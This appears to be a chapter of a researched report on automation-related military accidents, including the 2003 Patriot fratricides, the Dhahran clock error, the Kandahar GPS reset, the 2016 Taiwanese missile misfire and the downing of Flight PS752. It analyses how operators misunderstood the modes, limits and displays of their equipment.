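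The Army had some warning, because a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, but nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Riggs's source for this was an internal Army report that John Pike, of the think tank GlobalSecurity, had found on an Army website. Riggs was in the operations centre in Kuwait when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. Raytheon's training equipment could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

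An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the engagement after the launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair and an example of hindsight bias. Central Command later announced that it would not discipline anyone.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board's task force identified three shortfalls. The first was that Mode 4 IFF (identification friend or foe) had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The task force was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. According to an Army briefing described by Government Executive, one reason for the poor performance was that interrogation signals from so many radars overloaded aircraft transponders.

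The second shortfall was in shared situation awareness. The links between Patriot, Aegis ships and radar aircraft, and the software for matching their tracks, were not good enough, though military planners tended to assume that these systems routinely exchanged and matched tracks. A battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield, and some had only a weak connection even to their own battalion.

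The task force's third criticism was that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and the Army trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense under heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The task force recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. It also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft.

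There were about 60 Patriot fire units in the theatre, so the task force estimated that they had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Even a very low failure rate could therefore lead to an accident. Two fatal errors in one million observations, for example, would be a failure rate of only 0.0002%.

### False alarms and missed missiles

When real threats are rare, even accurate software can produce a large share of false alarms. The share depends on four numbers:

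Share of alarms that are false = (N × f) / (N × f + M × d)

N is the number of friendly sorties, f is the proportion of them that the software mistakes for missiles, M is the number of real missiles and d is the proportion of those that it detects. For Iraq, N is 41,000 and M is nine. The error rates below are only illustrative.

If the software detects all nine missiles and misclassifies one friendly sortie in 10,000, it will produce about four false alarms, and roughly 31% of its alarms will be wrong. With one error per 1,000 sorties, it will produce 41 false alarms, and 82% of its alarms will be wrong.

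One remedy is to raise the threshold, so that the software needs stronger evidence to label something a missile. But it may then miss real missiles. At the highest threshold in the table, it misses two of the nine.

| Threshold (illustrative) | Misclassified sorties | False alarms | Real missiles missed | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 0 | 82% |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 | About 4 | 0 | 31% |
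| High | 1 in 100,000 | About 0.4 | 2 | 6% |

Raising the threshold from medium to high avoids between three and four false alarms but lets two more missiles through. That could easily do more harm than good, because not every false alarm leads to a launch and commanders in 2003 feared chemical warheads. Lowering the threshold from medium to low stops no more of these nine missiles, though it might catch one that flew unusually. Iraq's cruise missiles were a real example of this problem, because they fly low and can manoeuvre, so radars may confuse them with aircraft. Patriot did not shoot down any of them.

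A working IFF reply or a shared track from another radar can reduce false alarms without making the crew miss more missiles, because it gives them a reason to reject a false alarm but not a real missile. This is a good argument for fixing Mode 4 and the data links before adjusting the classification rules.

The example is much simplified, since one sortie may pass several radars and errors may cluster where signals interfere. Crews also ignored or rejected most false tracks, which Riggs says numbered in the hundreds. Other systems raised false alarms too. The Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets* counts at least 60 false missile alarms in the 1991 Gulf War, excluding Patriot's own false targets, and most of them came from misread satellite data.

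### Hawley's assessment

Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units in 2003, or 18%, were friendly fire. Eleven is too few to establish a long-run rate, but Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, considered the figure unacceptable. In 2004 he asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

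Hawley, who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, traces the problem to the origin of its automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, a short-lived American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when commanders would accept great risks. Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, where objects are harder to tell apart. Its automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

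When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it told crews not to use automatic mode. It began relying on that mode in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missile engagements were too fast and complex for people to control step by step. After the war, the Army was convinced that Patriot had done well, although a clock error had kept one battery from intercepting a Scud missile. It then reduced its crews' training and experience. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against this reliance on automatic mode but could not persuade the Army's system and training developers.

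For Vane's study, Hawley's team read the inquiry documents, interviewed people around Fort Bliss and watched crews train. They concluded that the designers had automated tasks without working out what operators would still have to do, or whether they could do it. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the Army did not fully correct the problem or teach crews about it. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

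The crews' training made matters worse. Units taught crews to fight air battles much as they taught them to set up equipment, as a routine to carry out correctly. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" and called the system too lethal for crews trained to such a limited standard. Personnel managers also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. In Hawley's view, the operators did what the Army had taught them. Operators could in principle stop a wrong engagement, but they lacked the expertise to judge the software's output and so had no effective control.

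Vane asked how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable, which invited a broad explanation. Hawley had predicted such accidents, so his retrospective study may overstate how predictable they were. The study also could not show that better-trained crews would have held fire. However, the Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about automation and training, and the RAF inquiry had criticised the same habits of firing early and trusting the system.

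### The case for automatic mode, and what the Army changed

Hawley does not want to abolish automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who must approve each shot may be overwhelmed. Even a single missile can leave them little time. Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles had to be detected and engaged within about 90 seconds, according to the Arms Control Association. An operator who distrusts accurate software can let a missile through, and that missile may kill far more people than the crew of one aircraft.

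False alarms would also make up a smaller share of all alarms under heavy attack. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles during the same 41,000 sorties, and the software had detected them all and misclassified one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, only about 2% of its alarms would have been false. Pausing to check each alarm would mostly have delayed correct shots. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine engagements of Iraqi missiles in 2003 to be successes and the ninth a probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

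The first response to the F/A-18 shootdown was too restrictive. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence and required approval for each engagement. Approval was often too slow for stopping a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to fire any more missiles that Patriot needed to stop. According to Hawley, the Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

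The U.S. Army also announced satellite radios for battalion command centres and software that was better at classifying aircraft and missiles and matching their tracks (*Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom*, 2004). It later added oversight to the chain of decisions before a launch, and tested a larger battalion control team modelled on an Aegis ship's. Instructors began to include incidents like those of 2003 in training and to teach trainees how to question the system's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was that the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. The RAF's reviewing commander asked for an IFF check after every take-off and a warning in the Tornado's cockpit for every kind of IFF failure.

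But training did not become much longer, and the Army kept moving operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When the Army tested new software and the new control team in 2006, friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent", Hawley wrote. Army evaluators concluded that the upgraded system demanded more of operators than the existing training standard prepared them for. The Army mostly left these human problems out of its request to release the software. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

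## What accidents have come from modes, resets and limits that operators did not know about?

The shootdowns by the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries each had several causes, but some smaller accidents happened mainly because operators did not know one or two facts about their equipment. The evidence for these smaller accidents is uneven. Government auditors examined the computer code behind one of them, while the public explanation of another came from a single unnamed official.

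### An unknown limit: Dhahran, 1991

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. It wounded another 97 people, and no Patriot missile was fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), traced the failure to an error in how the Patriot battery's computer handled time.

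A Patriot radar began by searching its whole beam. When it detected something that resembled a Scud, the computer used the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The system then processed only the echoes from a small window around that point, called the range gate. If the object appeared inside the window, the system confirmed it as a Scud, and the battery could engage it. If the window was in the wrong place, the system lost the missile.

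The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, one tenth is a fraction that repeats forever (0.000110011001100…), just as one third is in decimal. The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so it cut the fraction short. GAO's figures imply that this made each tenth of a second about 0.000000095 seconds too short.

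This is a tiny error, but the clock ticked 36,000 times an hour. After 100 hours it had ticked 3.6 million times:

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. GAO calculated how far the window would move from the centre of the target:

| Hours since restart | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) | Shift as a percentage of the window |
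|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

Israeli crews measured the 20% shift at eight hours, and the other percentages are based on the assumption that the shift grew steadily. Officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the shift reached 50%. The distances in metres are less certain because they imply that a Scud flies at about 2,000 metres per second. GAO elsewhere gives its speed as 3,750 miles per hour, which would make the last shift about 575 metres. Either way, the battery at Dhahran had been running for five times as long as it could run before it lost the ability to track Scuds.

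The prediction depends on the time between two moments, so a slow clock would cause almost no error if both readings were wrong by nearly the same amount. The usual explanation for the larger error is that an earlier software update had made the conversion more accurate in some parts of the program but not in others, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

Engineers originally designed Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, where a battery would run for only a few hours before moving. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, the batteries mostly stayed in one place and defended it around the clock. The crew at Dhahran presumably believed that a battery running normally could track a Scud, and GAO describes no display that would have shown them otherwise.

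The Army had two weeks' notice. The project office received the Israeli measurements on 11 February, but officials assumed that the Israelis were unusual in running their batteries for eight hours or more at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, but did not use the Israeli data to work out when a battery would fail. The calculation is simple, since a window that shifts by 20% in eight hours shifts by 50% in 20 hours.

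On 21 February the office sent users a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and leave the target offset. The message gave no number of hours, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. A crew used to running for days could have read "very long" as weeks, and "offset" did not suggest that the battery might miss a Scud altogether. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

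The evidence for the fault is strong, because GAO's staff studied the relevant programs and checked the Army's findings independently. There is less direct evidence of what happened that night, because Patriot had no built-in data recorder and American commanders had decided against external ones, fearing they might shut the system down. GAO also does not discuss what the other five batteries around Dhahran were doing. Even if the battery had tracked the Scud and fired, it might have missed.

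### An unknown reset: Afghanistan, 2001

On 5 December 2001 an American B-52 bomber dropped a 2,000-pound satellite-guided bomb on US soldiers and their Afghan allies north of Kandahar. Pentagon officials said that day that the bomb had killed three Americans and five Afghans and wounded 19 other Americans (*Defense Department Report, December 5*). According to Dawn's *Karzai lucky to be alive* (2002), it also injured Hamid Karzai, soon to be Afghanistan's interim leader.

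The bomb hit the coordinates it was given. The error arose in a hand-held GPS receiver that an Air Force controller on the ground was using to work out the position of a Taliban outpost. *'Friendly Fire' Deaths Traced to Dead Battery* (Loeb, 2002) reports a senior defence official's account. The controller had already calculated the outpost's latitude and longitude in degrees, minutes and seconds for a strike by a Navy F/A-18. The B-52's crew needed the position in decimal degrees, so he calculated it again. The receiver's battery died just after he recorded the result.

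The controller changed the battery, and the receiver came back on displaying its own location, as its makers had programmed it to do. He did not know about this default, so he believed the coordinates on the screen were still the target's and passed them to the bomber.

The change of format may have made the mistake harder to spot. In an invented example, an outpost at 31°45′36″ north is at 31.7600 degrees, and a position one kilometre to the south is at about 31.7510 degrees. Someone who had just been working in degrees, minutes and seconds would not easily see that 31.7510 was wrong, and both numbers look like latitudes near Kandahar. The real coordinates would have posed the same difficulty.

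The official called it "an understandable mistake under the stress of operations" and thought that the Air Force and Army had a serious training problem. That is fair, but a controller under fire has a lot to remember besides his training. Showing the user's own location when a GPS receiver is switched on is also a sensible default for most users. It was dangerous here because the controller was using the same screen for a target's location.

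Loeb relied on this one official, and US Central Command would not comment because it was still reviewing its investigation. The Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. Bomb That Nearly Killed Karzai* supports the main point, reporting that defence officials concluded that the airman had failed to re-enter the target's coordinates after changing the batteries. Loeb called him a combat controller, but the Los Angeles Times describes him as a member of a tactical air control party, with less training than a combat controller. Time's 2014 retelling has the receiver itself transmitting the wrong aim point to the bomber. The earlier versions, in which the controller passed on the coordinates, are more credible. The battery explanation is probably right, but it has less support than GAO's account of Dhahran.

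### An unknown mode: Taiwan, 2016

On the morning of 1 July 2016, the crew of a Taiwanese corvette were preparing for an evaluation at a naval base in Kaohsiung when one of them launched a live Hsiung Feng III, a supersonic anti-ship missile. It flew for about two minutes and hit a fishing boat 40 nautical miles away, killing the captain, Huang Wen-chung, and injuring the other three people aboard.

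The corvette's missile console had a training mode and a combat mode. Crews used combat mode for real launches and for testing the firing circuits with a training set, which stands in for a missile and cannot launch anything. So using combat mode that morning was not necessarily a mistake. The ship carried four missiles and only two training sets. A removable plug called the safety connector completed the firing circuit for each position, and the manual prohibited crews from attaching it during tests unless they meant to launch.

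Taiwan's Control Yuan, a branch of government that investigates officials, reconstructed the events in two documents. According to one of them, the impeachment text *彈劾案文*, Chief Petty Officer Chen Ming-hsiu thought the evaluation required the whole system to be ready, including the live missiles. He sent a sailor for four connectors, and the sailor attached them to the two training sets and two live missiles. When the console's display developed a fault, the chief had the connectors removed. Petty Officer Kao Chia-chun found them in the radar room and reattached all four.

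Once a new display panel was in place, the chief put the console in combat mode and tested the circuits. He told Kao to enter two simulated targets and keep the system ready for the evaluators, then left for five to seven minutes to report the repair and get a drink of water. Kao, alone at the console, decided to practise the launch procedure. He chose a two-missile attack, and the system automatically selected missiles 1 and 3, according to the Control Yuan's *糾正案文*, a demand for corrective action by the defence ministry. Position 1 held a training set, so nothing launched from it, but missile 3 was live.

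Kao had not noticed that the console was in combat mode, and he evidently expected a simulation. Human-factors researchers have long studied this kind of error, which is called mode confusion. But even in combat mode, the same steps would have done no harm if the crew had attached connectors only to the training sets.

The information he needed was on the screen. The Control Yuan found that the console showed missiles 3 and 4 as live and missile 3 as ready to fire. It also found that the console kept its last mode through a restart, so it could start in combat mode without the crew choosing it. This was a hazard, but it may have played no part that morning, because the chief reportedly selected combat mode after the repair.

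Accounts differ on how the console came to be in combat mode. On the day of the accident, an unnamed ministry source told Defense News (2016) that an enlisted sailor had switched it from simulation to combat. The ministry's investigation later found that the chief had set it, according to the Central News Agency's *Poor discipline blamed for Navy's July missile accident* (2016). In 2017 a court found that he had failed to notice the setting after testing the circuits, according to the Liberty Times. The two later findings deserve more weight than the first-day source, and they are compatible if the chief set combat mode for the test and then forgot about it.

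It is also unclear what Kao meant to do at the last step. A vice admiral said Kao had hit the launch button by accident, according to Chen Wei-han's *MND explains cause of missile incident*. But the launch procedure required pressing a firing key and then a confirmation key, so a stray press is unlikely. He probably meant to press both and did not expect a missile to leave the ship. He pressed "cancel" afterwards, but it was too late. The ministry told the Liberty Times that nobody could destroy the missile in flight because the navy fitted self-destruct devices only for formal exercises.

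The court sentenced the chief to two years in prison, Kao to 18 months and the ship's weapons officer to 14 months. The Control Yuan's evidence suggests that the problems went well beyond these three men. The chief testified that his ship had connected live missiles in evaluations three years in a row. The examiner denied allowing this, but sailors from another corvette that did the same said he had never objected. Until 2013 the navy's scoring sheet made it clear that the check used a training set in training mode, but later versions left this out.

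The Control Yuan found that nearly six years after the missile entered service on this class of ship, the navy had written no drill instructions for it and no operating manual specific to the class. Some officers told investigators that they did not really understand the weapons and left the details to petty officers. Kao had slept for about four hours. Despite the lack of written instructions, most crews seem to have understood the rule, since ten of the 12 ships in the class had drawn only two connectors for their evaluations.

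### Automatic guns

Warships carry the Phalanx, a 20-millimetre gun with its own search and tracking radars, as a last defence against missiles. In its automatic mode, it picks targets by how they move and does not check IFF. Two Phalanx accidents in the 1990s have much less public documentation than Dhahran or the Taiwanese launch, and the details below come from brief accounts rather than full investigations.

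On 25 February 1991, the day of the Scud attack on Dhahran, Iraq fired anti-ship missiles at the American battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material meant to draw missiles away. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri, two or three miles away, without seriously hurting anyone. The frigate's crew presumably expected the gun to fire only at missiles, and may not have considered that it would fire even if a friendly ship was beyond its target. It is unclear why the gun's software treated the drifting chaff as a threat.

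In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx gun in the Pacific. An American A-6 Intruder was towing the target on a long cable, and the gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators reportedly concluded that an officer had ordered the gun to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within its engagement area. If so, he probably believed that the gun would fire at the towed target, as planned. The gun's radar did not distinguish the aircraft from other objects within range.

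The deadliest accident with an automatic gun happened in October 2007 at the South African Army's training centre at Lohatla. During a live-fire exercise, a twin-barrelled 35-millimetre Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung to the side and fired toward other soldiers, killing nine and injuring more than a dozen. People often cite the case as an early example of a robot weapon killing soldiers on its own side.

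That reputation comes largely from the first few days. An army spokesman said that the computerised gun appeared to have jammed and then fired out of control. Outside commentators guessed that the cause was a software fault before investigators had finished examining the gun. This was plausible, since a computer can aim this type of gun through powered drives, and an incorrect command could turn the barrels the wrong way, but no one has publicly identified any faulty software.

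In early 2008 the defence minister announced that the army's board of inquiry had blamed an undetected mechanical failure. The failure was reportedly in a small pin in the mechanism that turns the gun. A pin that broke while the gun was firing would explain both the swing and the shots to the side without a second fault, and the board could inspect the broken part. But the army was investigating itself, and a hidden defect was a convenient finding because it put little blame on the crew or the organisers of the exercise.

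The mechanical explanation is better supported. If it is correct, the Lohatla accident was mainly a malfunction and only partly a misunderstanding. The crew relied on a part that had failed or was about to fail. They did not misread the gun's software or mode, so understanding its automation better would not have saved anyone.

### Design changes that would have revealed the hidden conditions

At Dhahran, the console could have displayed the hours since the last restart and sounded an alarm well before the count reached 20, but someone would first have had to calculate that limit, which the Army had not done. The software could also have displayed how far each tracked missile was from the centre of its window. Crews might then have seen the offset growing before anyone knew the cause, though only where there were Scuds to track.

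The GPS receiver could have shown the words "own position" beside the coordinates when it came back on. This label is probably a better choice than leaving the screen blank until the user re-entered a target. A blank screen would have been safer for calling in air strikes, but worse for a soldier who had switched the receiver on to find out where he was.

On the Taiwanese corvette, one more symbol might not have helped, because the screen already showed that missile 3 was live. A console that always restarted in training mode, and needed an officer's key to enter combat mode, would have been much harder to misread. The confirmation step could also have named the live missile that was about to launch. According to Chen, the navy promised to redesign the system. The Control Yuan reported that the navy also banned crews from using the training sets and safety connectors separately. But the crew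 had already broken a similar rule, and a connector that physically did not fit a live missile during a test would work even if they forgot the new one.

A camera aligned with the barrels would have let the officer on the Yugiri see that the gun was pointing at the aircraft. Later versions of the Phalanx carry an infrared camera. The Jarrett would have benefited instead from a display of friendly ships along the line of fire, out to the full range of the rounds. In automatic mode, the crew might have no time to look at the display, so the gun would have to hold fire by itself. It might then fail to stop a real missile that passed in front of a friendly ship.

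At Lohatla, a sensor on the mount could have cut off the firing circuit when the gun's direction differed from the one the crew had set, provided the sensor worked independently of the part that broke. A metal stop that kept the barrels from turning toward people would have protected them better, because it would have worked even if nobody had noticed the fault.

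## Why have ground missile crews shot down airliners?

Ground missile crews have shot down airliners mostly because they mistook the planes for military aircraft or missiles. In at least one case, the missile seems to have switched targets after launch. In January 2020, an Iranian crew near Tehran shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people aboard. The crew's display was probably turned more than 100 degrees away from north, so the airliner leaving Tehran appeared to be arriving from the direction of Iraq. As with the GPS receiver in Afghanistan, the equipment gave a precise position that was wrong for the operator's purpose.

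The public evidence comes mainly from two governments. Iran's investigators gave their account in the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020) and in a longer final report in March 2021. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, had officials check Iran's claims against public material and classified intelligence, and published their findings in Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021).

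### The launcher at Bidkaneh

On 3 January 2020 an American drone strike killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. At about 2:00 on 8 January Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops. It expected the Americans to strike back, so it put its air defences on their highest alert and stationed mobile launchers around Tehran.

One of these was a Russian-made Tor-M1, operated by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a force separate from Iran's regular army. The vehicle had reached Bidkaneh, west of the capital, at around midnight. A Tor is a single vehicle with a search radar, a tracking radar, missiles with a range of 12 to 16 kilometres and a crew of three or four. Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the commander of the IRGC's aerospace force, later said that the air-defence network had warned its units several times that night of incoming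 cruise missiles. The crew therefore had reason to expect an attack, as the crew of the Vincennes had in 1988.

Flight 752, a Boeing 737 bound for Kyiv, left Tehran's international airport at 6:12. Its course, climb and transponder signals were normal. Less than three minutes later the Tor's operator fired at it.

### A display turned away from north

A bearing is a direction measured clockwise from north, so east is 90 degrees and south is 180. A launcher's radar measures the direction of a target relative to the vehicle. To place the target on a map, the system must also know which way the vehicle is facing, and the crew have to align it with north when they set it up. If they get this wrong, every bearing on the screen is wrong by the same amount:

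Displayed bearing = true bearing + alignment error (minus 360 if the sum is more than 360)

The Civil Aviation Organization of Iran put the error at 107 degrees. When the operator detected the airliner, its true bearing was 143 degrees, south-east of him, in the direction of the airport. The screen showed it at 250 degrees (143 + 107), a little south of west. The airliner was flying north-west on a course of 309 degrees, but with the error added it appeared to be flying north-east toward Tehran, on a course of 56 degrees (309 + 107 − 360).

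| | True | On the display |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing from the launcher | 143° | 250° |
| Course | 309° | 56° |
| Position, if the aircraft was 10 km away | 6 km east and 8 km south | 9.4 km west and 3.4 km south |
| Distance, speed and height | Correct | Correct |

The investigators gave the displayed course as 52 degrees, not 56. The difference may come from small timing errors, since they considered their times accurate only to within three seconds. Their final report changed the alignment error to 105 degrees, which makes little difference.

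The error rotates the whole picture around the launcher without distorting it. An aircraft flying toward the launcher still appears to be flying toward it, at the right speed and distance, so nothing on the screen looks wrong. But in the example in the table, the aircraft's symbol is 16 kilometres from its true position. The crew could find the error only by comparing the screen with another reference, such as the position of the airport or a track from another radar.

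Height and speed were better clues. Missile experts told the Canadian team that the misalignment would not have affected the Tor's readings of either. An airliner that has just taken off is climbing, whereas a cruise missile usually flies low and fairly level, but the team did not know how precisely this Tor measured height. The team also suggested that the operator may have been watching an assigned sector that he thought faced Iraq, and become fixated on whatever appeared there.

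### Forty-five seconds

The operator detected the airliner at 6:13:56, according to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran. At 6:14:21 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but recordings indicated the message did not get through. He classified the target as a threat and fired at 6:14:41, 45 seconds after detecting it and 20 seconds after trying to report it. Hajizadeh had said the operator had ten seconds to decide. Hajizadeh may have been counting from a later moment, but Iran has not explained the difference.

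If the target had been a cruise missile, waiting would have been dangerous. A cruise missile flying at 240 metres per second covers 12 kilometres in 50 seconds, and attackers often strike air-defence launchers first. Even so, IRGC procedure prohibited an operator who could not contact the centre from firing without an order.

This rule should have made the misalignment harmless. The defence publisher Janes (2020) pointed out that the air-defence coordination centre had cleared the Ukrainian flight for departure, so it might have recognised the airliner and the alignment error if the operator's message had arrived. That assumes the operator was calling this centre, which Iran has not made clear.

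The first warhead exploded near the aircraft about 18 seconds after launch. The Tor guides its missiles by radio, so if the operator had realised his mistake in that time, he could probably have made the missile miss by ending the guidance. His radar kept tracking the aircraft, and he fired again at 6:15:11. The burning aircraft crashed at 6:18:23.

### What Iran and Canada agree on

For three days Iranian officials denied that a missile had hit the aircraft. They then admitted it and blamed human error. The two governments' later accounts overlap more than their tone suggests:

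| Question | Iran's investigators | Canada's team |
|---|---|---|
| Was the Tor misaligned? | Yes, after the crew moved it | Probably, but Iran has not shown how |
| When was it operating? | From 6:07, after a period on standby | Probably for about six hours |
| Did the operator try to contact command? | Yes, but the message failed | Unconfirmed |
| Did he have permission to fire? | No | No sign that he did |
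| Did he mistake the airliner for a threat? | Yes | Probably |
| Who else was at fault? | Military decisions were outside the inquiry's scope | His commanders, and the officials who left the airspace open |

Iran's final report runs to more than 145 pages, but its statement of causes is only two paragraphs long, according to an AFP story on SpaceWar. AeroInside's *UIA B738 at Tehran on Jan 8th 2020, lost height after departure* (2021) quotes the statement, which begins with the launch of two missiles and the explosion of the first near the aircraft. That opening is true but does not explain why the crew fired.

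The misalignment is hard to explain. Iran said the crew moved the Tor 100 metres at 4:54 for tactical reasons and failed to realign it. Global Affairs Canada's experts said such a system does not normally need realigning after a short move under its own power. It could lose its orientation if the crew shut it down and moved it by trailer, but nobody has shown that they did.

Iran also said that the Tor was on standby until 6:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The Canadian team found this hard to believe on a night when the IRGC expected an attack. Four other airliners had left the airport between 4:54 and 6:12. If the Tor was switched on and misaligned, those flights should have appeared to come from much the same wrong direction. The team thought it very likely that the operator had discussed some of them with his commanders. In that case, the commanders missed several chances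 to find the error.

This argument is plausible, but it assumes the Tor was already on. A crew who switched on the radar at 6:07 would have had no earlier departures to compare, which would explain why nobody noticed the error. The Canadian team drew on classified information but published none that settles the question.

It is equally unclear why the message failed. Hajizadeh suggested jamming or an overloaded network. Tehran's military prosecutor said that theories of hacking or disruption were unsubstantiated. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought that either the network lacked capacity or the people in the command post had too much to do. However, an overloaded network should have affected other launchers too, and Iran has not reported problems with them.

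Iran also has not explained what the other crew members were doing or how the operator had trained. The Canadians had information that he might have been a Tor instructor, but could not confirm it. They also did not know whether the vehicle had working identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment. The airliner's transponder worked, but some Russian interrogators use a different frequency band from civil transponders, so the Tor may have been unable to interrogate it. The Tor may also have had a television camera, but it was still dark.

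Iran's investigators wrote in 2020 that they had access to the people and records they needed to investigate the downing of flight PS752. But their final report left the military's conduct for the armed forces to examine. Canada's transport safety board had sent an expert under the international rules for accident inquiries, but the expert had no power to investigate, according to the board's chair and its director of air investigations in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (Fox and Van Themsche, 2021). The board objected that the investigation excluded the military. Bulldozers had cleared much of the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it.

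The most important missing evidence is the Tor's recordings. They could show when the radar was on, how it displayed the earlier airliners and whether the screen showed Flight 752 climbing. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the main remedy is a better alignment check, a more reliable radio link or stricter supervision. Iran told airlines that the military had fixed the problems, but did not say how.

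There is good evidence, but not proof, that the operator misunderstood his display. The misalignment fits the known facts and the Tor's design, but the figures come from Iran, which had an interest in blaming one crew. If the account is right, an operator who knew about the error would probably have held fire, because he would have seen that the aircraft was coming from the airport. Firing without permission was a different kind of failure, because the operator did not need to understand the radar to wait for permission.

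Some relatives of the victims believe that Iran shot the aircraft down on purpose. In 2021 an Ontario judge ruled that the attack was probably intentional, in a civil case that Iran did not defend. The Canadian team found no evidence of an order or a plan. The second missile does not show intent either, because an operator who believed he was under attack would also have fired again at a target that kept flying. The case that Iran was reckless is much stronger, mainly because it let airliners fly. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused Iran of recklessness in his message introducing the team's findings.

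### Why Tehran's airspace stayed open

Closing the airspace would have left the crew with few or no airliners to confuse with missiles, but it stayed open, so they had to pick out a possible attack from normal traffic. That morning, 21 airliners had landed at the airport and nine had taken off before Flight 752 left. No American attack came, so every warning of a cruise missile that night was apparently false.

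Iran's stated reason was a military risk assessment. According to Global Affairs Canada, the military rated the risk of misidentification as "very high" for flights crossing the border with Iraq, "high" on four air routes in western Iran and "low" for departures from Tehran. Controllers emptied the western routes from about 5:15. The military reasoned that there would be too little time to redirect aircraft near the border if the Americans attacked. Iranian officials also argued that Iran had managed civil flights safely throughout the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s.

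The military's only precaution for Tehran was to require, from about 4:00, that every departing flight get its approval before starting its engines, so that air-defence units could identify airliners correctly. Flight 752 received approval at 5:55, but Iran has never shown that anyone passed the flight's details to the Tor crew. If nobody did, the approval protected the airliner only if the operator could reach his command and waited for an answer.

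The Canadian team considered the "low" rating badly flawed. Iran had put launchers on high alert under the flight paths of its main international airport, which suggests that it thought the area might be attacked. The need for quick decisions, which justified clearing the border routes, also applied around Tehran. According to the team, Iran's military later repeated the assessment, this time including the crew's errors, and still concluded that the flight had been safe to depart.

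The airlines could not easily make up for this. Iran issued no warning for the Tehran area before the shootdown. The US aviation authority barred American carriers from Iranian airspace at 3:40, but Ukraine was not on its distribution list. Reports of the missile attack on the bases in Iraq were public by then, so an airline could have learned of the general danger, but not of the launcher beside the airport.

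It is less clear who decided to keep flights going, and why. The Canadian team thought Iran's top security council very likely had the final say. Critics have suggested that the government wanted to avoid revealing its planned attack on the bases, or even hoped airliners would deter an American strike. Secrecy would not explain why the airspace stayed open for four hours after the attack, and there is no public proof that the government hoped to use airliners as a deterrent. Officials may simply have trusted the approval system and wanted to avoid the cost and alarm of a closure.

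### Siberia Airlines 1812: a missile that found another target

On 4 October 2001 a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Tel Aviv to Novosibirsk broke up over the Black Sea, killing all 78 people aboard. Ukrainian forces were holding a live-fire exercise in Crimea at the time. The Interstate Aviation Committee, which investigates air accidents in much of the former Soviet Union, concluded that a missile from an S-200, a long-range Soviet system, had hit the airliner.

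An S-200 missile steers toward a ground radar's signal reflected off the target, and has no means of identifying the aircraft that reflects the signal. In the usual explanation, another missile destroyed the target drone first, and the S-200 missile flew on and homed on the airliner, which was well over 200 kilometres from the launch site in roughly the same direction as the drone. A radar beam widens with distance, so one aimed at a drone can also illuminate an aircraft far behind it. A beam one degree across, for example, is more than four kilometres wide at 250 kilometres.

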